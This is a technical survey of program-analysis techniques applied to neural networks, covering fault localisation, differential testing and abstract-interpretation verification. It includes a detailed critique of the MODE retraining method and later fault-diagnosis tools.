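# Program analysis for neural networks: comparing activations, comparing model versions and bounding outputs

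## A neural network seen as a program

Program analysis is the branch of computer science that works out how a program behaves, such as whether it can crash, which line causes a wrong answer, and what values a variable may take. Researchers developed its methods for code that people write by hand. A neural network is a large formula whose numbers, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. But a computer still runs it step by step like any other software, and in the late 2010s researchers began to apply the older methods to it. They used three in particular: locating a fault by comparing failing runs with successful ones, running several programs on the same input to see whether they agree, and computing what a program can output on a whole set of inputs without running it on each.

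### Dynamic and static analysis

A dynamic analysis, such as testing, runs a program and records what happens. A static analysis examines the code to draw conclusions about every possible run. Ernst's *Static and dynamic analysis* describes the limits of each. Dynamic analysis is exact about the recorded runs, but other runs may differ, so testing can find errors without proving that none remain. Static analysis covers the untested runs too, but it loses detail. Because a program can have infinitely many inputs, the analysis tracks a simplified description of the program's state, and its conclusions may be weaker than the truth. For example, a static analysis of a function that returns the absolute value of its argument might establish only that the result is never negative, which is correct but useless for some purposes.

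How far to trust a static tool depends on two properties, soundness and completeness. A verifier, for example, tries to prove or refute a stated property for every input in a region. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property it is given. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that answers "don't know" to everything is sound. Achieving both is hard, and for arbitrary programs it is impossible, because program verification is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every property of every program.

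One difficulty in testing is knowing whether the output was right. A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to determine what the right output would have been. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. A formal specification or the previous version of the program can serve as an oracle. A crash is wrong under almost any specification, so testers can catch it without writing one. When nothing else is available, the tester has to ask a person, which is slow.

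### Where the three methods come from

Programmers often debug by comparing a run that fails with a similar one that works. Andreas Zeller turned this comparison into an algorithm, delta debugging. It splits the difference between the two runs into pieces, tests which pieces still trigger the failure, and repeats with smaller pieces until removing any single one makes the failure disappear. Zeller tried it on a crash in the Mozilla web browser in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. In 35 minutes, 139 automated runs reduced 95 user actions to 3 and 896 lines of HTML to one.

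*Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2002) then moved from inputs to the contents of memory. The GNU C compiler crashed on a short program containing "+1.0" but compiled the same program without it. Zeller paused both runs at the same point, listed the variables whose values differed, copied some of the failing run's values into the working run, and let it continue to see whether it now crashed. This revealed a chain of causes in which the addition of 1.0 put an addition operator into the compiler's internal representation, the operator produced a cycle in what should have been a tree, and the cycle crashed the compiler. The method is the closest software precedent for comparing activations inside a neural network, but it also changes the differing values and checks that the failure follows, which is much stronger evidence than the differences alone.

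A cheaper relative, spectrum-based fault localisation, needs only a record of which statements each test executed. Jones, Harrold and Stasko, in *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, coloured every statement by its part in passed and failed tests. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, turned the colour into a score for each statement s:

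suspiciousness(s) = F / (P + F)

Here F is the share of all failing tests that execute s, and P is the share of all passing tests that do. Their example is a function that should return the middle of three numbers x, y and z. Line 7 mistakenly returns y instead of x. Only one of the six tests fails, the input 2, 1, 3, which returns 1 instead of 2. Line 7 also runs in one of the five passing tests, 3, 3, 5, where the mistake has no effect because x equals y. Its score is therefore 1 / (1/5 + 1), or 0.83, the highest in the program. Lines that every test executes score 0.5. A stricter rule that clears any line a passing test executes would have cleared line 7.

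*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) takes another approach to the oracle problem. Differential testing runs two or more implementations on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault, so nobody has to know the right answer. McKeeman, who tested C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL, generated random C programs, fed each to several compilers and looked for differing results. The testing found a compiler that failed on a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros, and another that rejected the legal expression `1==1==1`. However, a disagreement does not prove a fault, because the C standard leaves some behaviour open, so two compilers can differ and both be right. Agreement proves even less, since compilers that share a mistake will give the same wrong answer. Both weaknesses apply to any use of differential testing.

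The third method, abstract interpretation, is static. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1977 paper by Patrick and Radhia Cousot. It runs the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of the values themselves. Where an ordinary run has x = 3, the analysis might have "x lies between 0 and 10", and after the instruction x = x + 1 it has "x lies between 1 and 11". Each kind of instruction has its own rule, which must produce a description that includes every value the program could reach, but may also include values it could not. If this enlarged set contains nothing bad, the program is safe on every input the analysis covers. The kind of description used, called the abstract domain, determines how much precision the analysis loses.

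### The network as a list of assignments

Albarghouthi (2021) writes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that "neural networks are programs." A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and usually passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The number it computes for a given input is its activation. The abstract of a grant that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded to Purdue University in 2019 describes activations as the values of the program's state variables and layers as phases of its execution.

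The most convenient non-linear function for this purpose is the ReLU, max(0, x), which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. It is an if-statement. A network with two ReLU neurons, small enough to check by hand, makes this visible. Its inputs x1 and x2 both lie in [−1, 1], and its output is y = ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2), where h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2. Written as a program:

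```
h1 = x1 + x2
h2 = x1 - x2
if h1 >= 0 then a1 = h1 else a1 = 0
if h2 >= 0 then a2 = h2 else a2 = 0
y = a1 + a2
```

Both branches of each if-statement give the same value when the condition is exactly zero, so the output never jumps. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) derives from this that a ReLU network can express only if-statements whose branches agree at the switching point. The program has no loops either. Recurrent networks, an older design for text and other sequences, do repeat a step, but the length of the input fixes the number of repetitions before the run starts. This mostly removes a classic difficulty of program analysis, not knowing how many times a loop will run.

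An ordinary program has execution paths, the different routes through its branches. The counterpart in a network is the activation pattern, the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off for a given input. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines it formally. Once the pattern is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula. The two-neuron network has four patterns.

| h1 | h2 | y | Upper limit on y |
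|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | h1 + h2 = 2·x1 | 2 |
| ≥ 0 | < 0 | h1 = x1 + x2 | 2 |
| < 0 | ≥ 0 | h2 = x1 − x2 | 2 |
| < 0 | < 0 | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2, and it is never negative, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The network reaches both bounds, since x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives y = 1 + 1 = 2, and x1 = −1, x2 = 0 gives y = 0. When x2 is 0 and x1 moves from 0 to 1, y equals 2·x1 and takes every value from 0 to 2. The true range of y is therefore [0, 2].

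Checking every pattern is feasible for two neurons, but n ReLUs can have as many as 2ⁿ patterns. For 300 neurons that is about 10⁹⁰, and practical networks have far more neurons.

### What does not carry over

The listing above makes a network look more like an ordinary program than it is, because a reader can follow it. A real network has millions of multiplications and additions that all look alike, with constants that nobody chose. Singh and colleagues point out that individual neurons lack the kind of meaning that program variables usually have, such as a distance or a customer's name, so even a correct proof about a network can be hard to interpret. Standard measures of test thoroughness are also less useful, because every input runs every assignment in the listing and a single test therefore executes all the arithmetic. Branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that the tests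 have taken, can't be applied to networks in any simple way. *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes several substitutes, such as checking that each neuron has been positive for at least one test input.

A network's behaviour is also more spread out than a program's. A programmer can fix the bad line in the middle-number function by changing one letter. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2018) observe in *MODE* that a network's misbehaviour usually involves a large set of neurons, and they consider it impossible to patch individual weights the way one patches source code. They instead train the network further on well-chosen examples. Training on many copies of the one input that failed does not work, because the network tends to memorise that input and do worse on others.

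Neural networks also lack a full specification. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small routine computed factorials correctly, which was possible because mathematics defines exactly what a factorial is, but no one can define recognising a cat that precisely. Albarghouthi concludes that proving a network fully correct is unrealistic, and that the most one can do is state some properties it should have.

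Failure also has a different meaning for a neural network. A single wrong answer proves that a factorial routine has a fault, but a single misclassified photograph proves very little about a network, since people misrecognise faces too and many tasks do not allow perfect accuracy. Ma and colleagues therefore say a model has a bug if its test accuracy on some label is lower than it would be had the training data matched the real world perfectly. That ideal accuracy cannot be computed, so in practice they count any improvement in the test score as a fix. The definition is workable but loose, because one can never quite establish that no bugs are left.

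### Three questions, and a property precise enough to prove

Without a specification, each of the three methods needs something else to judge the network by. Comparing activations uses the labels that people attached to the test data to sort runs into right and wrong, then tries to locate the fault by finding which neurons behave differently when the network errs. MODE is the best-known example. Differential testing, used by the 2017 tool DeepXplore, compares the network with another one to find whether they differ and on which inputs. Abstract interpretation bounds the output over a whole region of inputs, and someone has to write down a property to check those bounds against.

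Singh and colleagues give the general form. A precondition φ describes a set of inputs, a postcondition ψ describes the acceptable outputs, and the verifier has to show that f(φ) ⊆ ψ: everything the network f produces from φ falls inside ψ. The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness, which holds when no change to an input within a stated size alters the predicted class. For an input c and a size δ, it reads:

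class(f(x)) = class(f(c)) for every x such that |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ δ for all i

Here class(·) picks the label with the highest score, and i runs over the components of the input, such as the pixels of an image. Albarghouthi uses a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.1. Testing every combination of just the darkest and lightest allowed values of each pixel would take up to 2⁷⁸⁴ runs, so proving the property by testing is not feasible. A single x that gets a different label, called a counterexample, refutes the property.

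The formula needs no oracle because it compares the network's outputs with each other instead of with a correct answer. This also makes robustness a weak property, since a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but nearly useless. Robustness is still hard to prove. For feedforward ReLU networks, whose signals run only from input to output, the problem is decidable but NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast with the size of the network in the worst case. Verifiers for large networks therefore tend to keep soundness but give up completeness, which means they sometimes fail to prove a property that is true.

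When a network's inputs have a plain physical meaning, people can specify more than robustness. One much-studied network advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions by scoring each possible manoeuvre and picking the one with the lowest score. One property specified for this network requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower. Writing that property required an understanding of collision avoidance, and it covers only a small part of what the system should do. Albarghouthi, among others, thinks that specifying properties is harder than proving them.

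## Comparing activations on correct and incorrect predictions

MODE applies Zeller's comparison of failing and successful runs to neural networks. It takes a label that a classifier handles badly, such as the digit 5, and looks for neurons that matter more when the network is wrong about that label than when it is right. It then uses those neurons to choose extra training images. Unlike Zeller, Ma and colleagues never copy values from one run into another to check that the differing neurons cause the errors. Their main evidence that MODE finds the right neurons is that accuracy rises after retraining, and the strength of that evidence depends on what they compared the rise with.

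### Two kinds of bug

MODE takes the network's design as given and deals only with faults that come from the training data. For each label, it needs the network's accuracy on that label's training images and on its test images, which the network did not see in training.

- Under-fitting bug: training accuracy ≤ θ and test accuracy ≤ θ
- Over-fitting bug: training accuracy − test accuracy > γ

A network under-fits a label when it has not learned it even on its own training examples, and over-fits when it has learned those examples too narrowly. In one case, a network had associated the digit 7 with a handwriting style that uses a crossbar. The user sets θ and γ. Ma and colleagues suggest a θ of about 90% for face recognition and 60% for language tasks.

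In the main experiments, the under-fitting bug was the label with the lowest training and test accuracy, and the over-fitting bug was the label with good training accuracy but the lowest test accuracy. Every model has a weakest label, so this procedure will find a "bug" in a good model as readily as in a bad one.

### Choosing a layer

Layers close to the input respond to simple features that many labels share, while layers close to the output respond to very specific ones. MODE looks for the layer at which further depth stops helping. For an under-fitting bug it works forwards from the input:

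1. Cut the network off after a hidden layer and freeze all the weights up to that point.
2. Attach a new output layer, with one output per label, and train only this layer on the original training data. The result is called the feature model.
3. Run the feature model on the test set.
4. Compare its results with those of the previous, shallower feature model, using the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
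5. If the distance is below a set threshold, stop and choose the layer before the current one. Otherwise move one layer deeper.

For an over-fitting bug, the algorithm searches the layers backwards from the output. Ma and colleagues report that training each new output layer takes seconds to a few minutes. The GitHub user fabriceyhc, in *mode_nn_debugging*, an informal replication project, calls layer selection extremely time-intensive and includes a variant that skips it. On four classifiers of digits with five layers each, the algorithm chose the layer that led to the best test accuracy after the repair, but this is less impressive because it uses the test set to choose.

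### What the heat maps contain

The new output layer has a weighted connection from every neuron in the chosen layer to every label. For each label, MODE takes the weights that lead to it, scales them to lie between −1 and 1, and uses them as that label's heat map. Activity in a neuron counts strongly towards the label if the value is near 1, counts strongly against it if the value is near −1, and has little effect if the value is near 0.

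A heat map is therefore a list of normalised weights and does not record how strongly the neurons fired. This is easy to misread. For example, the lecture slides *Debugging* (Stipnieks and Busch, 2020) describe the heat maps as feature values averaged over the correctly or incorrectly classified images. These averages can differ greatly from the weights. A neuron that fires strongly on every image has a high average, but if its connection to the label is weak, its value in MODE's heat map is close to zero.

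The misreading is understandable because the original description has a gap. MODE needs up to three heat maps for a label l: HC for images correctly classified as l, HM for other images misclassified as l, and HW for images of l misclassified as something else. But a trained output layer has only one list of weights per label, whichever images pass through it, and Ma and colleagues never explain how to get three lists out of it. The version in the slides can at least be implemented as written, because averaged activations would automatically differ between the groups. MODE might instead fit a separate output layer to each group. The code does not obviously settle the matter either, since the description of the repository that the paper cites, *buggymodels* by dnnmode, mentions only a collection of buggy models.

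Once the heat maps exist, the rest is subtraction. For each neuron i, the differential heat map for an under-fitting bug is

DHM[i] = HM[i] − HC[i]

A large positive value marks a neuron that matters more for wrong predictions of label l than for right ones. For under-fitting bugs, MODE also computes a second map, which shows what is unique to l. It subtracts each other label's HC from l's HC and keeps, for each neuron, the difference closest to zero. For an over-fitting bug, it takes each neuron's strongest value across the HW maps, one for each wrong label, and subtracts HC.

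Activations enter the calculation only now. MODE runs each candidate image through the network up to the chosen layer, which gives a list of activations v, and computes the dot product with the differential heat map D:

score = v₁·D₁ + v₂·D₂ + … + vₙ·Dₙ

### A three-neuron example

Suppose the chosen layer has three neurons and the network often mistakes other digits for a 1. The weights and activations below are invented, and each heat map is a row of weights divided by the largest absolute value in that row.

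| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to label 1, correct predictions | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Heat map HC | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Weights to label 1, wrong predictions | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Heat map HM | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Differential heat map, HM − HC | −0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Activations on new image A | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Activations on new image B | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Neuron 3 appears to respond to a misleading feature. Both new images show a 1. Image A scores 2·(−0.5) + 3·0 + 0·0.75 = −1, and image B scores 1·(−0.5) + 3·0 + 2·0.75 = 1. MODE gives priority to A, because training on 1s that lack the misleading feature should teach the network to recognise a 1 without it. Neuron 2 is the most active on both images but doesn't affect the scores, because its weight is the same in both heat maps.

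Lower scores are better here. Elsewhere, Ma and colleagues describe the differential heat map as pointing towards the most effective fix, which would make higher scores better, so an implementer has to reverse the sign for this map.

The map of unique features for label 1 is made by subtracting the HC of each other label from the HC of label 1 and keeping the value closest to zero at each position. Suppose HC is (0.75, 0.5, 0.25) for the digit 7 and (−0.5, 1, 0.5) for the digit 2. The differences are (0.25, −1, 0) and (1.5, −1.5, −0.25), so the map is (0.25, −1, 0). A scores −2.5 on this map and B scores −2.75, so A is again slightly ahead.

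MODE then retrains the network on a mixture of one selected image to every three random ones. The random images are included to stop the network from over-fitting to the buggy label. Ma and colleagues tried three proportions of selected images on one digit classifier. With 5%, the repair worked but needed many more samples. With 25%, it was quickest. With 45%, accuracy on the buggy label improved fast, but over-fitting soon set in and accuracy fell both on that label and overall.

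### The experiments

The evaluation covers 29 models, 20 of which classify small images from three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Ma and colleagues trained them on only 30% of the data to leave room for improvement. They reserved 50% for repairs and used 10% each for validation and testing.

They compared MODE with two alternatives. One retrains on images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce artificial images by training a generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real images. The other retrains on the images that the model had misclassified. The averages for the buggy label were:

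| Data | Before | MODE | Best GAN | Misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 75% | 93% | 85% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 91% | 74% | 74% |

The accuracy of the whole model also rose, from 85% to 93% on the two simpler collections and from 84% to 91% on CIFAR-10. On the simpler collections, MODE took 7 minutes on average and the GAN approach took 78, hence the paper's claim that the GAN approach needs 11 times as much training.

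For three further tasks (recognising faces, detecting eyeglasses and estimating a person's age group), they had no GANs and compared MODE with random selection of the same number of images from the same reserve. Each cell gives the model's overall accuracy, then its accuracy on the buggy label.

| Task and bug | Before | MODE | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, over-fitting | 76% / 65% | 88% / 84% | 79% / 72% |
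| Faces, under-fitting | 72% / 64% | 85% / 86% | 78% / 70% |
| Eyeglasses, over-fitting | 83% / 74% | 89% / 88% | 84% / 77% |
| Eyeglasses, under-fitting | 82% / 75% | 88% / 83% | 84% / 79% |
| Age group, over-fitting | 33% / 13% | 46% / 38% | 32% / 33% |
| Age group, under-fitting | 25% / 11% | 42% / 36% | 32% / 25% |

The last six models were existing ones with fairly high accuracy and no obviously bad label. For these, both MODE and random selection used GAN images. MODE raised one digit classifier's accuracy from 95.2% to 97.4%, while random selection lowered it to 94.8%. On a CIFAR-10 model, MODE raised accuracy from 87.3% to 93.2%, and random selection left it at 87.3%.

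### How much the analysis contributed

The headline comparison with GANs is weak evidence that the heat maps help. MODE chose from a reserve of real photographs and digits, while the alternative used artificial images, some so noisy that people could hardly read them. Any sensible way of adding real images might have beaten the GANs. The factor of 11 also depends partly on the rules for stopping. Retraining continued until the bug counted as fixed or the run reached a limit on samples or time. The GAN runs in the table reached a limit, so their average time mostly reflects where the researchers set that limit.

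Random selection from the same pool is a much fairer baseline, and MODE beat it in all six cases above, often by a wide margin. But MODE deliberately picks images of the buggy label, and some of the gain may come from simply having more of them, which doesn't require a heat map. In an example with the digit 1, Ma and colleagues added 500 selected 1s and 1,500 random images, which would have included about 150 more 1s. A purely random batch of 2,000 has only about 200 1s, less than a third as many. The comparison lacks a control that adds 500 randomly chosen images of the buggy label and 1,500 random ones. Without it, we can't tell how much the differential heat map improves on collecting more examples of whatever the model gets wrong.

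The researchers also used the test set to find the worst label, to choose the layer and, after every batch of 2,000 images, to decide whether to stop, although they had a validation set for such decisions. This makes the reported figures somewhat optimistic, but it cannot explain most of the improvement. The repairs in the main experiment used only one or two batches, so there were few chances to stop when test accuracy happened to be high. A tenth of the MNIST data contains 600 to 700 images of each digit, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points at 75% accuracy, far below the average gain of 18 points. A more serious problem is that the main tables give one figure per bug and no spread over repeated trainings.

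The paper also concludes from the higher overall accuracy that MODE introduces no new bugs. That does not follow, because accuracy rises whenever a repair fixes more inputs than it breaks. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) measured both the inputs fixed and the inputs broken for 16 later repair methods. One of them, DeepRepair, retrains on images altered to resemble the failures. On 5,000 test digits it raised accuracy from 97.90% to 98.01%, a net gain of five or six images. The study's figures imply that it fixed about 24 images and broke about 18. Inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong are called negative flips, and Ma and colleagues did not count them. Retraining seems especially prone to them. *Arachne* (2019) compares retraining with its own method, which changes selected weights directly, and finds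 that retraining is more accurate but more likely to disturb behaviour that was correct before.

It is also unclear whether these models had bugs in any useful sense, because any improvement counts as a fix and a model trained on 30% of the available data is easy to improve. The digit classifiers in the main experiment started at 82% to 89% accuracy and ended at 92% to 94%, whereas You and colleagues started their repair from a small MNIST network that scored 97.9%. Ma and colleagues reply that lack of data did not cause the bugs, and report that many of the repaired models did better than the same models trained on the whole original dataset. In the only example they give figures for, a digit classifier scored 92% when trained on all 60,000 images and 94% when trained on 30% of them plus 2,000 that MODE had assembled. If that result is stable, it is the best argument in the paper, since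 it suggests that the choice of images can matter more than their number, but the difference is only two points.

### Later tests and simpler rivals

There is little independent evidence on MODE, and it is much less favourable. *NNrepair* (2021), which introduces a competing repair method, reports tests of MODE on two MNIST classifiers, averaged over ten attempts. Accuracy rose by 0.37 points on a model that started at 96.34% and fell by 0.40 points on one that started at 98.89%. None of the ten attempts improved the better model, and results varied from one retraining to the next. The competing method gained only 0.20 and 0.02 points on the same models. Both models had far fewer errors to fix than the deliberately weakened ones of 2018, so the test does not contradict the original results, but it suggests that those results are little help in predicting how MODE would perform on a properly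 trained model. The replication project by fabriceyhc has a suitable control, a copy of the model that receives random data, and tries nine ways of matching images to heat maps, but its description reports no results.

You and colleagues list MODE but did not test it, because they compared only methods from 2019 onwards. They tested a similar method, HUDD, which groups failing images by their internal heat maps and retrains on new images similar to typical members of each group. To avoid the leakage described above, they gave every method a separate repair set, chose the best repaired model on validation data and used the test set only at the end. HUDD was among the best for accuracy, with a relative gain of 5% on a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and greyscale images. However, the average relative gain across the methods that retrain or adjust the whole model was 0.17%.

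It takes less computation to choose the images on which the model is least confident. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compared 39 selection methods, not including MODE, on three image collections and a set of film reviews, with 100 separately trained models for each. The simplest confidence score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to its most likely label. On a version of MNIST with added corrupted images, retraining on randomly chosen data raised accuracy from 93.68% to 95.52%, and choosing by this score added another 0.90 points. A method that compares an image's activations with those of the training images added 0.80 points, but took over 17 minutes to rank a test set that the confidence score ranked in about a second. Some methods based on which neurons an image activates did worse than random selection,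 one of them by 1.87 points.

In Weiss and Tonella's published results, no method beat random selection by much more than 1.5 points. MODE's advantage on faces was 9 points for the over-fitting bug. The settings differ, since Weiss and Tonella selected from unlabelled data and did not target one weak label. Still, a confidence score is the obvious baseline for any method of this kind, and Ma and colleagues did not compare MODE with one.

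*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) presents the better-founded version of the idea. For each class, the method trains a linear classifier to predict from an image's features whether the model will get the image right. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary then points from easy images to hard ones, much as a differential heat map is supposed to. Two changes address weaknesses in MODE. The method checks the classifier on held-out images, which shows whether the errors follow a consistent pattern before anyone acts on it. It also takes the features from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, because the activations of the network being debugged can be a poor guide to what its failures have in common. For example, a network that has memorised its few training photographs of older women may represent new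 ones quite differently.

They tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 20 broad classes of images, such as aquatic mammals, each made up of five narrower ones, such as beavers. To create a known fault, they removed a large share of one narrower class from each broad class's training data. Images chosen by the linear classifier improved accuracy on the underrepresented classes more than images chosen by low confidence or at random, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

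## Ranking suspicious neurons, and what became of the idea in language models

The Tarantula formula scores a line of code by how often it runs in failing and passing tests. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applies the same counting to neurons and produces a ranked list of those that tend to be active when the network is wrong. This takes far less work than making MODE's heat maps. The ranking does not show that those neurons cause the errors, so much of the later work tests for causation, either by intervening on neurons or by changing weights and checking that the errors go away. In language models, researchers now use the contrast between right and wrong runs mainly to predict mistakes.

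### Counting active neurons

Every input passes through every neuron, so "executed" needs a substitute. DeepFault treats a neuron as active on an input when its activation exceeds a set threshold. It runs the trained network on a labelled test set and makes four counts for each hidden neuron:

- af: neuron active, prediction wrong
- as: neuron active, prediction right
- nf: neuron inactive, prediction wrong
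- ns: neuron inactive, prediction right

A suspiciousness formula turns these counts into one score. Besides Tarantula, Eniser and colleagues took two other formulas from software debugging:

Ochiai = af / √((af + nf) × (af + as))

D* = af³ / (as + nf)

A neuron's Ochiai score is the geometric mean of the share of failures that activate it and the share of the inputs that activate it that are failures. Suppose a network gets 50 of 1,000 inputs wrong. Neuron A is active on 40 of the 50 failures and 100 of the 950 passes, so it scores 40 / √(50 × 140) = 0.48. Neuron B is active on 45 failures and 900 passes, so it scores 45 / √(50 × 945) = 0.21. B is active on more failures than A, but its activity is a poor sign of an error because it is active on almost every input.

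| Neuron | Active on failures | Active on passes | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 100 of 950 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 582 |
| B | 45 of 50 | 900 of 950 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 101 |
| C | 5 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 3 |

The formulas can disagree. D* ranks neuron C last, but Tarantula ranks it first because it is never active on a passing input, even though it could account for at most five of the 50 errors.

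Eniser and colleagues tested the rankings on three small digit classifiers and three classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. They took images that a network classified correctly, adjusted the pixels slightly to raise the activations of the most suspicious neurons, and checked whether the network then misclassified them. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons. On one digit classifier, accuracy on the altered images was 20% for the ten neurons that Ochiai ranked highest and 75% for ten random ones. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 16% for Ochiai, 79% for random neurons and 90% for D*, so D* did worse than random selection there.

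DeepFault's experiment shows that the suspicious neurons influence the prediction, but it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that their weights are badly trained. The method analyses each class separately, so a neuron that is active when the network misreads a 1 as a 7 may simply be a good detector of 7s. Increasing its activation on an image of a 1 would produce an error even if its weights were perfect.

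The single threshold is also arbitrary, since some neurons have far larger activations than others. In *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each neuron from the distribution of its outputs. They use the ranking to generate new images for retraining and describe the scores as measures of correlation.

### From correlation to cause

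A neuron can be active on most failures without causing any of them. For instance, it might respond to thin pen strokes, and thin digits may be hard to read for other reasons. It might also just pass on an error from an earlier layer.

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) addresses inherited mistakes by ranking paths through the network instead of single neurons. It finds the paths with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score backwards among the neurons that produced it. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a sum with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The method then scores the paths with formulas such as Tarantula and makes images that activate the suspicious ones.

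The best version of the path method reached a fault detection rate of 96.75%, against 89.90% for DeepFault. It also used a new procedure for making the images, which activates the neurons of a path one after another while keeping the earlier ones active. With DeepFault's procedure, the path method reached only 60.61%. The improvement therefore seems to come from how the images are made, and the experiment gives little reason to think that paths locate faults better than neurons do.

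A more direct test is to intervene. Suppose someone forces neuron A to output zero on all 1,000 inputs. If the errors fall from 50 to 20, A was contributing to them. If they stay at 50, it was only active at the same time, and if they rise to 70, it was doing useful work. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, build their method CARE on a standard measure of this kind, the average causal effect:

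ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

Here E is an average, and do(x = 1) means setting x to 1 regardless of the value it would otherwise have had. In CARE, x is a neuron's activation and y measures the misbehaviour. CARE computes the effect for every hidden neuron and treats the top 10% as candidates for repair. This is much closer to Zeller's experiments on memory than a suspiciousness score is. But it examines neurons one at a time, so it can miss a fault that appears only when several act together.

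### Faults in the training program

Some mistakes affect all of a network's weights, so there is no bad neuron to find. For example, a programmer might pick the wrong loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) or a learning rate that makes each training step too large. Other tools look for these mistakes and report a layer or a setting to change.

*DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) records activations, weights and weight updates during training and checks for warning signs, such as invalid numbers or weights that have stopped changing. On 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub, it detected 34 faults and located 21. The best built-in check in the neural-network library Keras detected 32 and located none.

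The tool deepmufl works on a network after training. Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, in *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, make many small changes to the network, called mutations, such as halving a neuron's weights or replacing its activation function. In one configuration, each mutation receives the score

F / (F + P)

where F is the number of previously wrong outputs that it alters and P is the number of previously right ones. The layer takes the highest score among its mutations. In their example, a network with two layers of ReLUs has to decide whether three lengths form a triangle, and it gets two of six test cases right. No mutation of the first layer alters a wrong output, so that layer scores 0. Halving the weights of a neuron in the second layer alters two wrong outputs and one right one, for a score of 0.67. Replacing that neuron's ReLU with softmax,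 a function that turns scores into probabilities, alters three wrong outputs and no right ones, for a score of 1. Softmax is in fact the correct choice for the last layer, and with it the network gets four of the six right.

On 109 bugs from Stack Overflow, deepmufl ranked the faulty layer first in 53 cases, while an older tool, DeepDiagnosis, detected 30. Each mutation is an intervention, so the results are better evidence about causes than a count of active neurons. Deepmufl is slow, but testing a random half of the mutations still found 49 of the bugs.

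Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, instead trained classifiers to recognise faults. They repaired 60 real programs, inserted faults to make 14,652 variants, and recorded measurements such as loss, gradients and memory use during training. They then compared their tool, DEFault, with four others on 52 real faulty programs:

| Tool | Accuracy in detecting a fault | Accuracy in naming its category |
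|---|---|---|
| DEFault | 94% | 63% |
| UMLAUT | 91% | 27% |
| DeepFD | 90% | 52% |
| DeepLocalize | 69% | 13% |
| AutoTrainer | 23% | 19% |

The second column uses a lenient measure, because a program may have several faults and identifying one of them counts as a success. DeepLocalize's results also depend heavily on the benchmark. It located more than half of the faults in its authors' collection but identified the fault category in only 13% of cases in this benchmark.

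General-purpose language models may already be better than these tools. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with four of them on 22 faults, 13 artificial and nine real. GPT-4 read the code and found 84% of the fault types on average, while the best specialised tool, DeepFD, found 31%. GPT-4 usually listed five to ten possible causes, which makes it easier to include the right one, but its precision was also higher, at 39% compared with at most 23% for the specialised tools.

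The tools scored poorly partly because most faults have more than one fix and the original scoring didn't count the alternatives. When Kim and colleagues searched for alternative fixes and accepted them too, DeepFD's score rose to 61% and GPT-4's to 91%. GPT-4 did worse on the real faults than on the artificial ones, finding 62% of the real ones before the researchers counted alternatives. It may have seen some of the real faults in its training data.

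*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) extended DEFault to faults that produce no error message in transformers, the design behind current language models. In one real case, a function in the image-generation library Diffusers merged three sets of weights into one, but a fine-tuning method kept training the three old sets. Training appeared to run normally but had no effect on the model. The new tool, DEFault++, measures each component separately. In detecting faults across 5,556 training runs, it scored between 0.826 and 0.909 on F1, a combination of precision and recall. In a study with 21 developers, it raised the share of correct repairs from 57.1% to 83.3%.

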